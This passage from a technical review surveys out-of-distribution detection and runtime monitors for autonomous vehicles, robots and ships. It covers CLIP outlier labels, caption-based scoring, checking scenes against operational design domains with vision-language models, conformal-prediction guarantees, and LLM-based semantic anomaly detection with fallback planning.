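It takes less computation to use the generative model only in advance, to list possible outliers, and have CLIP score new images. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends EOE, in which a language model generates the list, by also showing the model pictures, though never the image under test.

To find unknown classes that resemble the known ones, a program first picks the photograph of each known class whose CLIP vector is closest to the class average. It gives this photograph and the class name to LLaVA-1.5 (2023) and asks for categories that look similar but belong to a different domain. The prompt gives grey wolf and red panda as sample answers for a husky, and blowfish for a basketball.

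Photographs of known classes turned out to be unhelpful for finding distant unknowns, because LLaVA kept suggesting things close to the picture. Xu and colleagues therefore have GPT-4 (2023) group the known classes into broad categories and have LLaVA name something unlike each one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), an image generator, draws the result. LLaVA then receives the drawing and writes the final label. With K known names and L outlier labels, CLIP scores an image as

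S(x) = max_{known i} p_i − 0.25 × max_{outlier k} p_k

where the shares p come from one softmax over all K + L names.

On the 10-class and 20-class ImageNet lists, with each used once as ID and once as OOD, the method's average FPR95 was 4.5%, compared with 6.7% for EOE and 7.4% for MCM. Giving CLIP the true names of the unknown classes reduced it to 0.2%, so better guesses at those names could still lower the error.

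The gains on distant unknowns are much smaller. With birds, cars, food and pets as ID, the method's average FPR95 was 1.43%, against 1.65% for EOE. A score based only on the highest similarity to a known name reached 1.59%. On the bird images, replacing the model's suggestions with random WordNet words raised FPR95 only from 3.9% to 4.3%.

Xu and colleagues also present results on all 1,000 ImageNet classes as proof that their method scales. Their best FPR95 was 57.3%, about one point lower than that of EOE, the only other method they compared. In Ming and colleagues' tests on the same four OOD collections, MCM had an FPR95 of 42.7% using the same version of CLIP and no words beyond the class names. On this evidence, the generated labels made detection worse at that scale.

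The method's first branch also needs photographs of the known classes, so the method is not strictly zero-shot, although Xu and colleagues call it that. The user also has to know whether to expect similar or distant unknowns. If that is unclear, Xu and colleagues suggest taking half of the labels from each branch.

### Captions that arrive with the image

*T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) starts from images that already have captions. It builds on Dual-Pattern Matching (DPM), which scores an image by how well it fits the known class names and by how closely its pattern of class probabilities resembles that of typical ID images. T-QPM applies the same two comparisons to the caption. CLIP's text encoder turns the caption into a vector, and T-QPM finds that vector's highest cosine similarity to a class name. It then converts the caption's similarities to all the class names into probabilities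 and compares them with the typical ID pattern.

S = S_image,names + β S_image,pattern − γ S_caption,names − η S_caption,pattern

The minus signs have a surprising effect: a caption that fits a known class makes the image look *less* normal. Naiknaware and Sekeh reason that such a caption may belong to an OOD image whose description overlaps with the known classes while its appearance does not. A toy shaped like a dog might be one example. But real dogs also have captions that mention dogs. Suppose the best caption similarity is 0.9 for a photograph of a dog, a known class, and 0.7 for one of a boat. The first caption term then lowers the dog's score by 0.2γ more than the boat's, and the image terms have to offset that difference.

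The overall results are nonetheless good. In one test, with CLEAR100 (photographs from successive time periods) as ID and COCO as OOD, T-QPM had an FPR95 of 17.4% in an early period and 20.5% in a late one, compared with 41.5% and 46.7% for DPM. T-QPM also recalculates the typical ID patterns for each period and trains two of its weights to keep scores stable when images are blurred or compressed. The published ablation, a test that removes parts of a method one at a time, removes only the training objectives and not the caption scores, so it cannot show how much the captions contributed.

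The figures are not entirely consistent. For the early period of the same test, the analysis of training settings gives an FPR95 of 10.3%, while the main result is 17.4%. A fourth training objective, which is included in the ablation but missing from the paper's formula, may explain the difference. Without that objective, FPR95 was 16.8%, close to the main result.

A camera on a car or robot doesn't supply captions, so a generative model would have to write them, and its mistakes would affect the score. If people or programs had written ready-made captions in different styles for the ID and OOD collections, a detector could learn to separate the styles and only appear to recognise the images. Naiknaware and Sekeh call caption quality a largely unexplored factor.

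### What the words leave out or make up

A description can be correct but too coarse to be useful. When Kim and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6 to explain its answers, it described a photograph of a junco as a bird and concluded that the image belonged to none of the 200 classes, although "junco" was one of them. InternVL2-26B made the opposite error with a photograph of a spider. It mentioned both the spider and its web, then chose the known class "spider web" with a confidence of 99.99.

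A program loses other details when it reduces a caption to separate words. If it keeps only the nouns, "a blurred photograph of a dog" becomes "photograph" and "dog", which omits the blur, the covariate shift in this case. Relations between objects are also lost, as Esmaeilpour and colleagues acknowledge. "A dog in a car" and "a dog under a car" produce the same two nouns, although only a dog under the car should stop it from moving.

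Models can also describe things that are not in the image. This is less of a problem in ZOC, because CLIP compares every proposed word with the image, and an invented object should score low. ReGuide has no such independent check, because the same model suggests the names and then chooses among them. If it mistakes a shadow for an animal when suggesting names, it may well repeat the mistake when choosing. Even a refusal can contain a false statement. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to one of the underwear photographs by writing that it could not see an attached image.

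A stated confidence is also generated text, so it can contradict the rest of the answer. In one case, a model predicted "great white shark" with a confidence of 0 and gave "hammerhead" 100. The explanations are no more reliable. LLaVA-1.6 correctly identified an ostrich and described it as a large flightless bird, then stated that it was not a bird. A safety engineer who read only the explanation would have reason to distrust a correct result, and a fluent explanation could just as easily make a wrong one seem credible.

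The generative models in these experiments all date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Within the InternVL2 family, AUROC rose from 56.9% with 4 billion parameters to 74.1% with 76 billion, which suggests that more capable models will do better. However, in Xu and colleagues' tests with food as ID, outlier labels from Qwen2-VL (2024) led to a worse FPR95 (3.7%) than those from the older LLaVA-1.5 (1.1%).

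Better recognition also doesn't determine which inputs the user counts as normal. GPT-4o rejected one ImageNet photograph labelled "chimpanzee" because it identified the object as a monkey figurine. That would be the right decision for a wildlife camera, but ImageNet counts such a figurine as a chimpanzee, so the alarm would interrupt a classifier trained on ImageNet that might have given the expected answer.

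## Checking a scene against written operating conditions

An image alone cannot show which inputs count as normal. The manufacturer of an automated vehicle defines this in advance by writing down an operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, gives the standard definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) records that these conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD*, an entry in an online vocabulary of standards terms, includes the example of a vehicle that operates only within a set area, in daylight, at up to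 25 mph.

Regulators increasingly rely on these descriptions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

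### Rain, heavy rain and a hiking trail

In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum compared the public ODD descriptions of ten driving systems from comma.ai, GMC and Tesla. GMC excludes "rain", while comma.ai excludes "heavy rain". Tesla uses "heavy rain" for some features and "rain" for another, so it presumably means different things by the two terms. Several descriptions exclude "sharp" curves, although engineers could state the curvature as a number.

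The lists are also incomplete. Openpilot, comma.ai's driving software, has an ODD with 11 conditions that a person can check in an image. Images of a drive-through lane and a hiking trail in comma.ai's own data violated none of them, though the company almost certainly didn't mean to include hiking trails. Even with the list, the researchers disagreed about some images and had to agree on extra rules and label everything again.

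### From a condition to questions

Hildebrandt and colleagues check images against an ODD in four steps:

1. A person or a language model rewrites each condition as a yes-or-no question.
2. A VLM answers every question about the image.
3. A program converts each answer to 0 (inside the ODD), 1 (outside) or −1 (undefined, for example because the model was unsure).
4. The image counts as inside the ODD only if every entry is 0.

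The condition "no heavy rain on unmarked roads" can be split into two questions, "Is it raining heavily?" and "Does the road lack lane markings?" The program has to treat the two answers as one entry and mark it "outside" only if both are yes. Otherwise, the fourth step would reject heavy rain on a well-marked motorway, which the condition allows.

The questions are also as vague as the original wording. The VLM's threshold for heavy rain may differ from the manufacturer's, and it is unclear whether a road counts as "unmarked" when water hides the paint. An engineer can at least see which answer caused the rejection, which is harder with the cosine similarities of a driver's sentences.

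### How many conditions the models recognise

In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs can recognise such conditions without task-specific training. They started from part of an international standard for describing ODDs and extended it to 232 concepts: 96 scenery elements, 55 road markings, 42 trigger conditions (such as signs that are hard to read), 27 traffic signs and 12 kinds of weather. They chose ten images, mostly taken in daytime, for each concept and left out moving objects such as pedestrians.

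Each image is labeled with only one concept, even if it shows several. The test therefore measures only recall, the share of images for which the model named the labeled concept. It cannot count false alarms, so a model that listed all 232 concepts every time would score 100%. The prompts discouraged this by promising rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones.

Ünal and colleagues first compared nine prompting methods on GPT-4o. The token counts leave out the images:

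| Prompting method | Prompt tokens | Times the image is sent | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five experts with reasoning steps | 24,460 | 5 | 0.73 |
| Five experts, each given earlier answers | 25,980 | 5 | 0.68 |
| Five experts with clearer label names | 12,258 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Five experts | 2,117 | 5 | 0.59 |
| All reasoning stages in one prompt | 23,600 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Five experts with retrieved definitions | 1,512 | 5 | 0.53 |
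| One flat list of concepts | 1,371 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Flat list, then a second look | 2,793 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Road type first, then matching concepts | 372 | 2 | 0.22 |

The "experts" are separate prompts to the same model, one for each group of concepts. In the best method, each prompt also lists the steps for deciding. With the weather prompt, for example, the model first checks whether there is precipitation, then determines what kind and how intense. Putting all the stages into one prompt of similar length did no better than five short prompts, so long instructions alone do not explain the gain.

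Methods that made later answers depend on earlier ones tended to do worse. Ünal and colleagues attribute this to errors that carry over from one stage to the next. If the model mistakes a country road for a motorway, later stages may leave out the right concepts. The retrieval method has a similar weakness, because it gives the model only the eight definitions that best match the model's first description of the scene.

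They then gave the best prompt to four models. The figures are recall:

| Type of condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scenery | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Road markings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Trigger conditions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Traffic signs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
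| All concepts | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Molmo failed most often on trigger conditions and weather, and also did poorly on lane counts and road damage. Maverick had trouble with rare markings and small defects. Ünal and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may suit users who care most about bad weather, but it beat Gemini on weather by three points, or about four of 120 images, and Maverick scored higher than both.

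These recall rates are too low for the example condition. If GPT-4o detects heavy rain at the average rate for weather concepts and an unmarked road at the average rate for markings, and the errors are independent, it will detect both in only 0.72 × 0.68 = 49% of cases, so the monitor would miss about half of the violations.

A second test used Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs in which people have labelled many objects per image, so it could also measure precision, the share of reported objects that are really there. Gemini found 97.7% of the objects, but 29% of its reports were false. GPT-4o found 92.2%, with 18% false reports. Molmo found 93.7%, but more than half of its reports were false. The categories, such as roads and buildings, are broader and more common than those in the first test, and Ünal and colleagues warn that the scores can make the models look readier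 than they are.

They conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a monitor on board a vehicle. They recommend the models for work that people can check afterwards, such as auditing a route before a system is allowed to drive it. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may well do better.

### Sorting recorded images

Hildebrandt and colleagues had already tried one such offline task, checking whether the recorded images on which driving software failed were inside the ODD. Developers want to know this because failures inside the ODD may point to a fault they need to fix, but checking every image by hand takes a long time.

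To find likely failures, the researchers ran three versions of openpilot on the same footage. They counted an image as failing if the steering angles differed by more than 45 degrees, and as passing if all three agreed to within 1 degree. They drew 250 images of each kind from each of three collections, two from comma.ai and one of dashcam videos from around the world, and labelled all 1,500 by hand.

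The best result came from GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model. In one comma.ai collection, 77 of the 250 failing images were inside the ODD. GPT-4V selected 25 images for review, which included 19 of the 77 but missed the other 58. Someone checking images in random order would need to look at about 62 to find 19, so GPT-4V improved efficiency by 147%. Vicuna, an open model, found more of these failures when the researchers chose its prompt using human labels. In the other comma.ai collection, it found 53 of 66, but a person would have to review 156 images to confirm them.

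The results look different if the same models serve as safety monitors. These figures cover all 1,500 images:

| Model | Inside the ODD, accepted | Outside the ODD, accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4V | 294 of 739 (40%) | 104 of 761 (14%) |
| Vicuna | 573 of 739 (78%) | 650 of 761 (85%) |
| Vicuna with chosen prompt | 656 of 739 (89%) | 514 of 761 (68%) |

GPT-4V would interrupt the system on most permitted images, partly because it often answered that it was unsure. Vicuna accepted a larger share of the forbidden images than of the permitted ones, even though 92.6% of its individual answers were correct. Most images satisfy most of the 11 conditions, so a model that nearly always answers "inside" gets most answers right, but a single missed violation is enough to make the overall verdict wrong.

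### Measured quantities in place of words

A formal monitor uses quantities instead of words such as "heavy". *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) expresses each basic condition as a number that is zero or higher when the condition holds. If a robot must stay at least 1 metre away from pedestrians and the nearest is 1.4 metres away, the number is 0.4. A condition that must always hold gets its lowest value over a period, and one that must hold at some point gets its highest. Two conditions joined by "and" get the lower of their two values, and two joined by "or" get the higher.

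The main monitor uses a dictionary of timed conditions, fixed before training. In the experiments it had 70 entries, one for each combination of seven basic conditions, five time windows and the choice between "always" and "at some point". A network predicts all 70 values from recent images, and a program can then evaluate any "and" or "or" combination of them without retraining the network.

The predictions may be too high, so the monitor subtracts a safety margin. *Conformal prediction* sets this margin from calibration episodes with known true values. The engineers record how far the network overestimates in each episode and choose a margin at least as large as the overestimate in about 90% of the episodes.

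Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the network predicts 1.2 for clearance in front and 0.7 for clearance on the left. Subtracting the margin gives lower bounds of 0.7 and 0.2. The bound for "clear in front and on the left" is the lower of the two, 0.2, so the monitor certifies it. If the prediction for the left were 0.4, the bound would be −0.1 and the monitor would report "uncertain". Taking the lowest or highest of several values never enlarges an error, so if all 70 bounds hold, the bound for every combination holds too, and a single calibration can cover the whole family of formulas.

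The published results use a smaller margin, recalculated for each formula from the stored calibration errors. This requires no new data, but each guarantee covers only its own formula. A margin that covered all the formulas at once would certify the same number of moments or fewer.

The guarantee also has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, the bound holds with at least 90% probability at one randomly chosen moment of a new episode, and in the stronger version it holds with at least that probability at all moments of the episode at once. Hoxha and colleagues tested both on recorded traffic from Waymo, with a rule that required clearance in front and on both sides. The rule held practically all the time, and the monitor certified 77% of moments under the weaker guarantee and 33% under the stronger one.

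Neither version guarantees that the monitor will catch 90% of dangerous moments. A guarantee averaged over mostly safe driving can still let the monitor miss many of the rare violations. In the Waymo test, for example, one safety condition held 96% of the time. Under the weaker guarantee, the monitor wrongly certified only 1.3% of all moments, but these made up 31.9% of the moments when the condition was violated.

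The guarantee also assumes that new episodes come from the same mix of situations as the calibration episodes. That assumption was reasonable in the Waymo test because both sets were random samples from one collection. It would fail if engineers calibrated the monitor in a dry city and used it in a rainy one. The network also received small overhead drawings of the traffic instead of camera images, so the test did not include glare or rain on the lens.

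To monitor the example condition this way, engineers would need calibration drives with measured rainfall and known road markings. They would also have to add the whole rule to the dictionary as one entry, "at every moment, no heavy rain or a marked road". Separate entries for "no heavy rain throughout" and "markings throughout" would not be enough. If a car drives through heavy rain on a marked road and turns onto an unmarked one after the rain stops, both are false, even though the car never broke the rule. A second monitor from the same study avoids this problem by predicting only the current values and combining them over time, though its margins grow faster for long periods.

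### Reference pictures in place of words

Some conditions are hard to measure but easy to photograph. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a condition by one or more reference pictures. An image encoder turns these and the current camera image into vectors, and the condition holds if the distance to the nearest reference is below a threshold. Formal rules combine these conditions over time. In one example, the references show a robot gripper that is not holding an object, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four frames the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the rule "always not holding" fails at the fourth frame, when the gripper has grasped the object.

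Here too, conformal prediction can set the threshold. For each calibration run, the engineers take the largest distance among the frames in which the condition is true. With 40 runs and a 90% target, they use the 37th smallest of these 40 distances as the threshold. In a new run, there is at least a 90% chance that the monitor recognises every frame in which the condition is true. This guarantee again assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. The method also requires someone to label every calibration frame.

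The guarantee does not limit false matches, and its value depends on what the pictures show. If they show a danger, such as a flooded road, it limits missed dangers. If they show permitted conditions, such as a clear road, it limits only false alarms, and any number of forbidden scenes could still be close enough to the pictures to pass.

On five real robot tasks, the method recognised stages such as gripping and releasing with an average F1 of 0.813. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM given a written description of each stage, scored 0.390. This comparison is weak evidence about larger VLMs. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that people cannot fully interpret the method's conditions, so it loses the main advantage of writing an ODD in words.

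### Permitted scenes that defeat the model

Even a perfect check of the written conditions would protect the vehicle only if failures happened outside them. The human labels from the openpilot study allow a direct test, since they remove the VLM's mistakes:

| Collection | Failing images inside the ODD | Passing images outside the ODD |
|---|---:|---:|
| comma.ai 2016 | 30.8% | 23.6% |
| comma.ai 2k19 | 26.4% | 11.2% |
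| Worldwide dashcam videos | 18.4% | 45.2% |

Failing images were outside the ODD far more often than passing ones, so the written conditions help predict failures. But even a checker that applied them perfectly would have missed 189 of the 750 failing images and rejected 200 of the 750 passing ones. In the full footage, passing images outnumbered failing ones by about 6.5 to one. If the same rates held there, about 70% of the checker's alarms on these two groups would interrupt steering that all three versions agreed on.

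Agreement between versions is an imperfect measure of success because all three could make the same mistake. Disagreement doesn't always mean failure either, since two very different steering angles can both be reasonable at an intersection. Intersections were the most common reason for an image to be outside the ODD, so this may explain some of the apparent link between leaving the ODD and failing.

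The mismatch is still to be expected, because an ODD describes the surroundings, not what the model has learned. Dario and colleagues note that leaving the ODD may reduce performance without making the system unsafe. Conversely, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes images that look perfectly valid and produce a confident output, even though the internal features the model normally relies on are missing. The monitor it proposes checks for those features and discards the prediction if they are absent.

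Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge any monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards. In their experiments, ranking monitors by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs did not identify the best one at catching errors. Engineers could test a monitor of written conditions the same way and use the failures it misses to improve the ODD. If openpilot fails in a drive-through lane, comma.ai can add such lanes to the exclusions. But if it fails on a dry, straight, well-marked road, there may be no condition to add, and the developers have to fix the model.

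## Robots and ships that reason about unusual scenes in text

A self-driving car can fail on a road where it is permitted to drive, even when every object in view is familiar. Tesla's driver-assistance system has disengaged because a truck ahead was carrying switched-off traffic lights, and other Teslas have braked for stop signs printed on roadside billboards. The cars arguably identified these objects correctly, so a detector that looks for unknown objects might well have accepted both scenes as normal.

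In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) use the term *semantic anomalies* for unusual combinations of familiar objects that mislead the system as a whole. A sentence can state that a truck is carrying traffic lights, a relation that a list of class names leaves out.

### Asking whether a scene could confuse the car

Elhafsi and colleagues built an early monitor on this idea. Twice a second, it did the following:

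1. OWL-ViT, an object detector that accepts labels in free text, searched the camera image for objects paired with phrases such as "near the road" or "on the bridge".
2. A program wrote the detected objects into a prompt.
3. The language model text-davinci-003 reasoned about the objects and stated whether any of them might cause an error or unsafe behaviour.

In the CARLA driving simulator, the monitor detected 92% of 50 anomalies and raised false alarms on 22% of normal observations. The false alarm rate was 46% on ordinary traffic lights.

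The counting method inflates the first figure. An anomaly counted as caught if the monitor flagged it at least once while it was in view, but every normal observation counted separately. If an anomaly stays in view for five seconds, a monitor that flags 22% of observations at random will also catch it 92% of the time. The language model was probably doing more than flagging at random, because a conventional detector with almost the same false alarm rate (21%) caught only 48% of the anomalies under the same rules. That detector measured how far image features lay from those of normal drives.

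Most of the errors came from the descriptions. OWL-ViT sometimes labelled a real stop sign as an image of a stop sign on a billboard, which made a normal scene look like the anomaly the monitor was meant to detect. With correct descriptions from the simulator, the language model detected all 50 anomalies with 8% false alarms.

A language model that receives only a list of objects has little chance of detecting that an entry is wrong. The language model monitor caught 9% of the mistakes made by the car's object detector. SCOD, a method that estimates the detector's uncertainty, caught 80% at a similar false alarm rate, so a car would need a monitor of this kind as well as the language model.

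A second experiment used a robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. The language model flagged 86% of added objects that resembled the blocks or bowls, and 16% of those that didn't. It missed a light brown fedora next to an orange bowl because the two colours looked similar but had different names. The arm also failed in about 30% of episodes with no added object, often by reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the table, and no description of the scene would have predicted these failures.

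### Comparing a scene with past experience

Asking a large language model about every frame is slow, and the model doesn't know what this particular robot handles well. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, therefore split the job in two. Their system, AESOP, first checks quickly whether a scene is unusual, and asks a slower language model about the danger only if it is. The fast check works as follows:

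1. A program describes each normal observation in text, including the robot's task and the objects in view.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector e_i, which the program stores.
3. The program does the same for a new observation, giving e_t, and finds the most similar stored description:

s(e_t) = −max_i cos(e_i, e_t)

4. It flags the observation if the score s exceeds a threshold τ.

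To set τ, the program scores each stored description against all the others and takes the value below which 95% of these scores lie. It has to leave out the description itself, which would otherwise match perfectly and score −1. Suppose τ is −0.95. An ordinary junction whose closest stored description has a similarity of 0.98 scores −0.98 and passes. A truck carrying traffic lights, with a best similarity of 0.90, scores −0.90 and triggers an alarm. (These figures are invented; most of the published tests use the five closest descriptions instead of one.)

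Sinha and colleagues compared this check with GPT-4 on synthetic text scenes for an air taxi. MPNet, an embedding model with 110 million parameters, classified 93% of the scenes correctly, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral classified 94% correctly. GPT-4 was correct on 75% when it answered immediately and 86% when it reasoned step by step.

The small models had a large advantage, though, because their store held 80% of the normal scenes, which together included almost every normal object, while GPT-4 had only the prompt. In this dataset, "flying bird" was normal and "a large swarming flock of birds" was an anomaly, a distinction that is clear from the stored scenes but may not be from general knowledge. The check's accuracy also depended on how many of the normal objects the store covered, so a robot with narrow experience would raise many false alarms.

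The slower model is meant to dismiss those alarms. Given only anomalies from the air taxi scenes, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning recommended a fallback for 89% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did so for 52% and 46%, which is close to guessing. Even GPT-4 would dismiss about one in nine of the dangerous anomalies that the fast check had caught.

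Sinha and colleagues also returned to the CARLA scenes with billboards and trucks. Here they compared text embeddings with CLIP's image vectors and with GPT-4V:

| Monitor | Anomalies caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4V with reasoning | 89 | 10 |
| CLIP image vectors | 86 | 5 |
| CLIP image vectors, new routes | 99 | 57 |
| Mistral text embeddings | 95 | 5 |
| Mistral text embeddings, new routes | 96 | 19 |

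On "new routes", the store contained no normal images from the roads where anomalies appeared. CLIP flagged more than half of the normal images, presumably because the streets looked different. The text method did much better, but its false alarms almost quadrupled, so the claim that changes in appearance don't affect it is too strong.

The text results also assume a perfect list of objects. With OWL-ViT's actual output, accuracy was 70% at best. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses image embeddings instead of text and aims to locate the anomaly within the image.

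### Keeping an escape route open

Sinha and colleagues measured how long each model took on a small computer of the kind a drone can carry, with the GPT models running in the cloud. The last column shows how far a car travels in that time at 50 km/h:

| Step | Mean time (s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---:|---:|
| OWL-ViT and MPNet | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Mistral embedding | 0.32 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning | 3.1 | 43 |
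| GPT-4 with reasoning | 18.9 | 262 |

A fallback that was available when the alarm went off may be out of reach by the time the language model recommends it. AESOP's planner guards against this by continually computing one normal path and several escape paths, each ending in a region where the robot can stay safely, such as an open field. The escape paths must be identical for the first K seconds, where K is an upper limit on the language model's response time. After an alarm, the robot follows this shared stretch until the model answers, and in practice it usually slows down. It then either resumes its task or branches off to the chosen region.

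Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot will reach the chosen region in time if the planner's model of its motion is correct and the answer arrives within K. The proof doesn't cover whether the language model chose a good region.

In 500 simulated drone flights, the planner always reached the region chosen by the language model. A planner that kept escape paths ready but ignored the delay before the model's answer succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for an escape only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. All three used the same language model to choose the region, so the differences came from the planning.

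The simulation planned 4 seconds ahead and allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer, which was too short for GPT-4's measured 18.9 seconds. For the physical drone, Sinha and colleagues used the faster GPT-3.5 Turbo, planned 10 seconds ahead and set K, the time allowed for the answer, to 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of 500 trial queries. About one answer in 20 could therefore arrive too late for the guarantee, though none did during the flights.

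### Preparing the reasoning in advance

AESOP relies on escape regions that an engineer has marked beforehand, and its planner doesn't check whether the way there leads past a fire. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, address both problems with a system called FORTRESS. It does its slow reasoning during normal operation and stores the results:

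1. An engineer writes a general strategy, such as landing on "empty flat roofs". Molmo, an open VLM, points to matching places in the camera image, and depth measurements turn them into coordinates.
2. A language model lists what could go wrong in these surroundings, with short phrases such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature".
3. For each of these failure modes, a program measures the distance (1 − cosine similarity) from its embedding to those of stored safe descriptions. It sets a threshold Δ so that nearly all the safe descriptions lie farther away than that.
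4. After an alarm, the program treats a place as unsafe if the description of its surroundings lies closer than Δ to any failure mode. A planner then searches for a path to one of the landing places that avoids all unsafe ones.

On the drone's computer, finding landing places took 5.8 seconds and listing failure modes took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the language model. Neither step delays the response to an alarm. During that response, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and the path search 1.3 seconds, so the path search caused most of the delay. FORTRESS needs a separate monitor to decide when to raise the alarm.

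Thresholds calibrated on descriptions of safe scenes can detect dangerous combinations. On a building site, a four-legged robot did not flag a person or a ladder alone, but it flagged a person standing on a ladder as "Worker Injury", although its stored descriptions contained no such case.

Ganai and colleagues compared the check with asking a reasoning model directly whether each scene was safe. The figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe scenes flagged and the share of safe scenes accepted, so random guessing would score about 50%. The boat and car scenes were synthetic text.

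| Method | Boat | Car | Building-site robot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Voyage AI embeddings | 97 | 89 | 73 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 81 | 90 | 66 |
| Qwen2 embeddings | 72 | 78 | 90 |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 76 | 86 | 85 |

The claim that FORTRESS is more accurate is based on the best embedding model in each column, which beat both reasoning models. But the best embedding model was different in each column. Only Voyage AI's had a higher average than o3-mini (86 against 84), and it did 14 points worse on the real robot. To choose between the embedding models, a developer would need labelled examples of dangerous scenes, and FORTRESS exists largely because those are scarce. FORTRESS's speed advantage is much clearer, since o3-mini took 3.2 seconds to judge one description.

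The check also depends on the list of failure modes and will miss any danger that resembles none of them. Ganai and colleagues argue that most dangers fall into a limited number of broad categories. In their tests on synthetic drone scenes, longer lists, of up to 50 modes, generally improved AUROC, which consistently exceeded 95% with OpenAI's embeddings. Any increase in false alarms from the longer lists was evidently small.

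In the CARLA simulator, a drone had to land on a roof in a city where some roofs held people, cars or fire engines. FORTRESS found and followed a safe path in more than 90% of attempts. A planner modelled on AESOP avoided collisions but not other dangers, and flew into places such as a rooftop party. Another planner kept four metres away from every detected object, harmless or not, and often found no route.

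### A lookout for a vessel without a crew

Ships move more slowly, which leaves more time to reason. Operators on shore may eventually supervise several autonomous vessels at once, and each vessel would have to stay safe after an alarm until a person takes over. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested whether a VLM could choose what to do during that time.

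Semantic Lookout marks the water in a single camera image and draws up to 15 numbered straight paths on it. The VLM picks one of the numbers, or 0 to hold position, and gives a short description of the scene and why it matters. Every path stays on the water and clear of its edges, so even a bad choice should not steer the vessel into a quay if the program has marked the water correctly.

The test used 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person overboard, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, and an image generator added the fires and signs. GPT-5 compared each model's answer with a human description and gave the answer an *awareness* score between 0 and 1. Recognising the hazard counted for half of the score, and understanding its implications and proposing a suitable action counted for a quarter each.

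| Model | Awareness | Mean time (s) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.866 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.866 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.833 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.830 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.768 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.507 | 4.5 |

GPT-5 with high reasoning took ten times as long as GPT-4.1 and scored 0.036 higher, well within the margin of error of about 0.06. The judge, GPT-5, wasn't shown which company had made each model, but it may still score answers worded like its own higher. Newer models have superseded all of these.

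Scores also varied widely between hazards, which the averages don't show. The lowest-scoring quarter of all answers included 64% of those about diver's flags, 30% of those about people overboard, and only 1% of those about fires. Models often mistook a distant swimmer for a buoy. The slower reasoning models tended to do better on the flags, so extra time may help more with small or rare cues than the overall scores suggest. Some answers that missed the hazard still advised slowing down and keeping clear, so an operator could easily think the model had understood the scene.

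Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people marked the acceptable paths for each image, and a path counted as acceptable if 60% of them agreed. The best model, GPT-5 with low reasoning, answered three times per scene, and its majority choice was acceptable in 27 of the 40 scenes. A fixed rule of taking the path farthest to starboard was acceptable in 20 scenes, and a rule of holding position in 18. The confidence intervals overlap (52–80% for the model, 35–65% for starboard), and the model was the best of many tried on the same scenes, so its real lead may be smaller.

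For the ten fires, Christensen and colleagues simulated the paths the model chose at a speed of one knot. After 60 seconds, the vessel was on average 3.5 metres farther from the fire than at the start, with results ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres farther. Keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. Holding position left the distance unchanged, which over the first ten seconds was slightly better than following the model's choice.

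These tests assume that the vessel is at rest when the alarm sounds. At its normal two knots, it would drift or drive about 31 metres during a 30-second wait. To raise the alarm, Christensen and colleagues adapted AESOP's fast check by having GPT-4o describe each image in one sentence. The adapted check caught all ten artificial anomalies in a small test, with about 4% false alarms, but could process at most one image a second.

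### Trials with a moving vehicle

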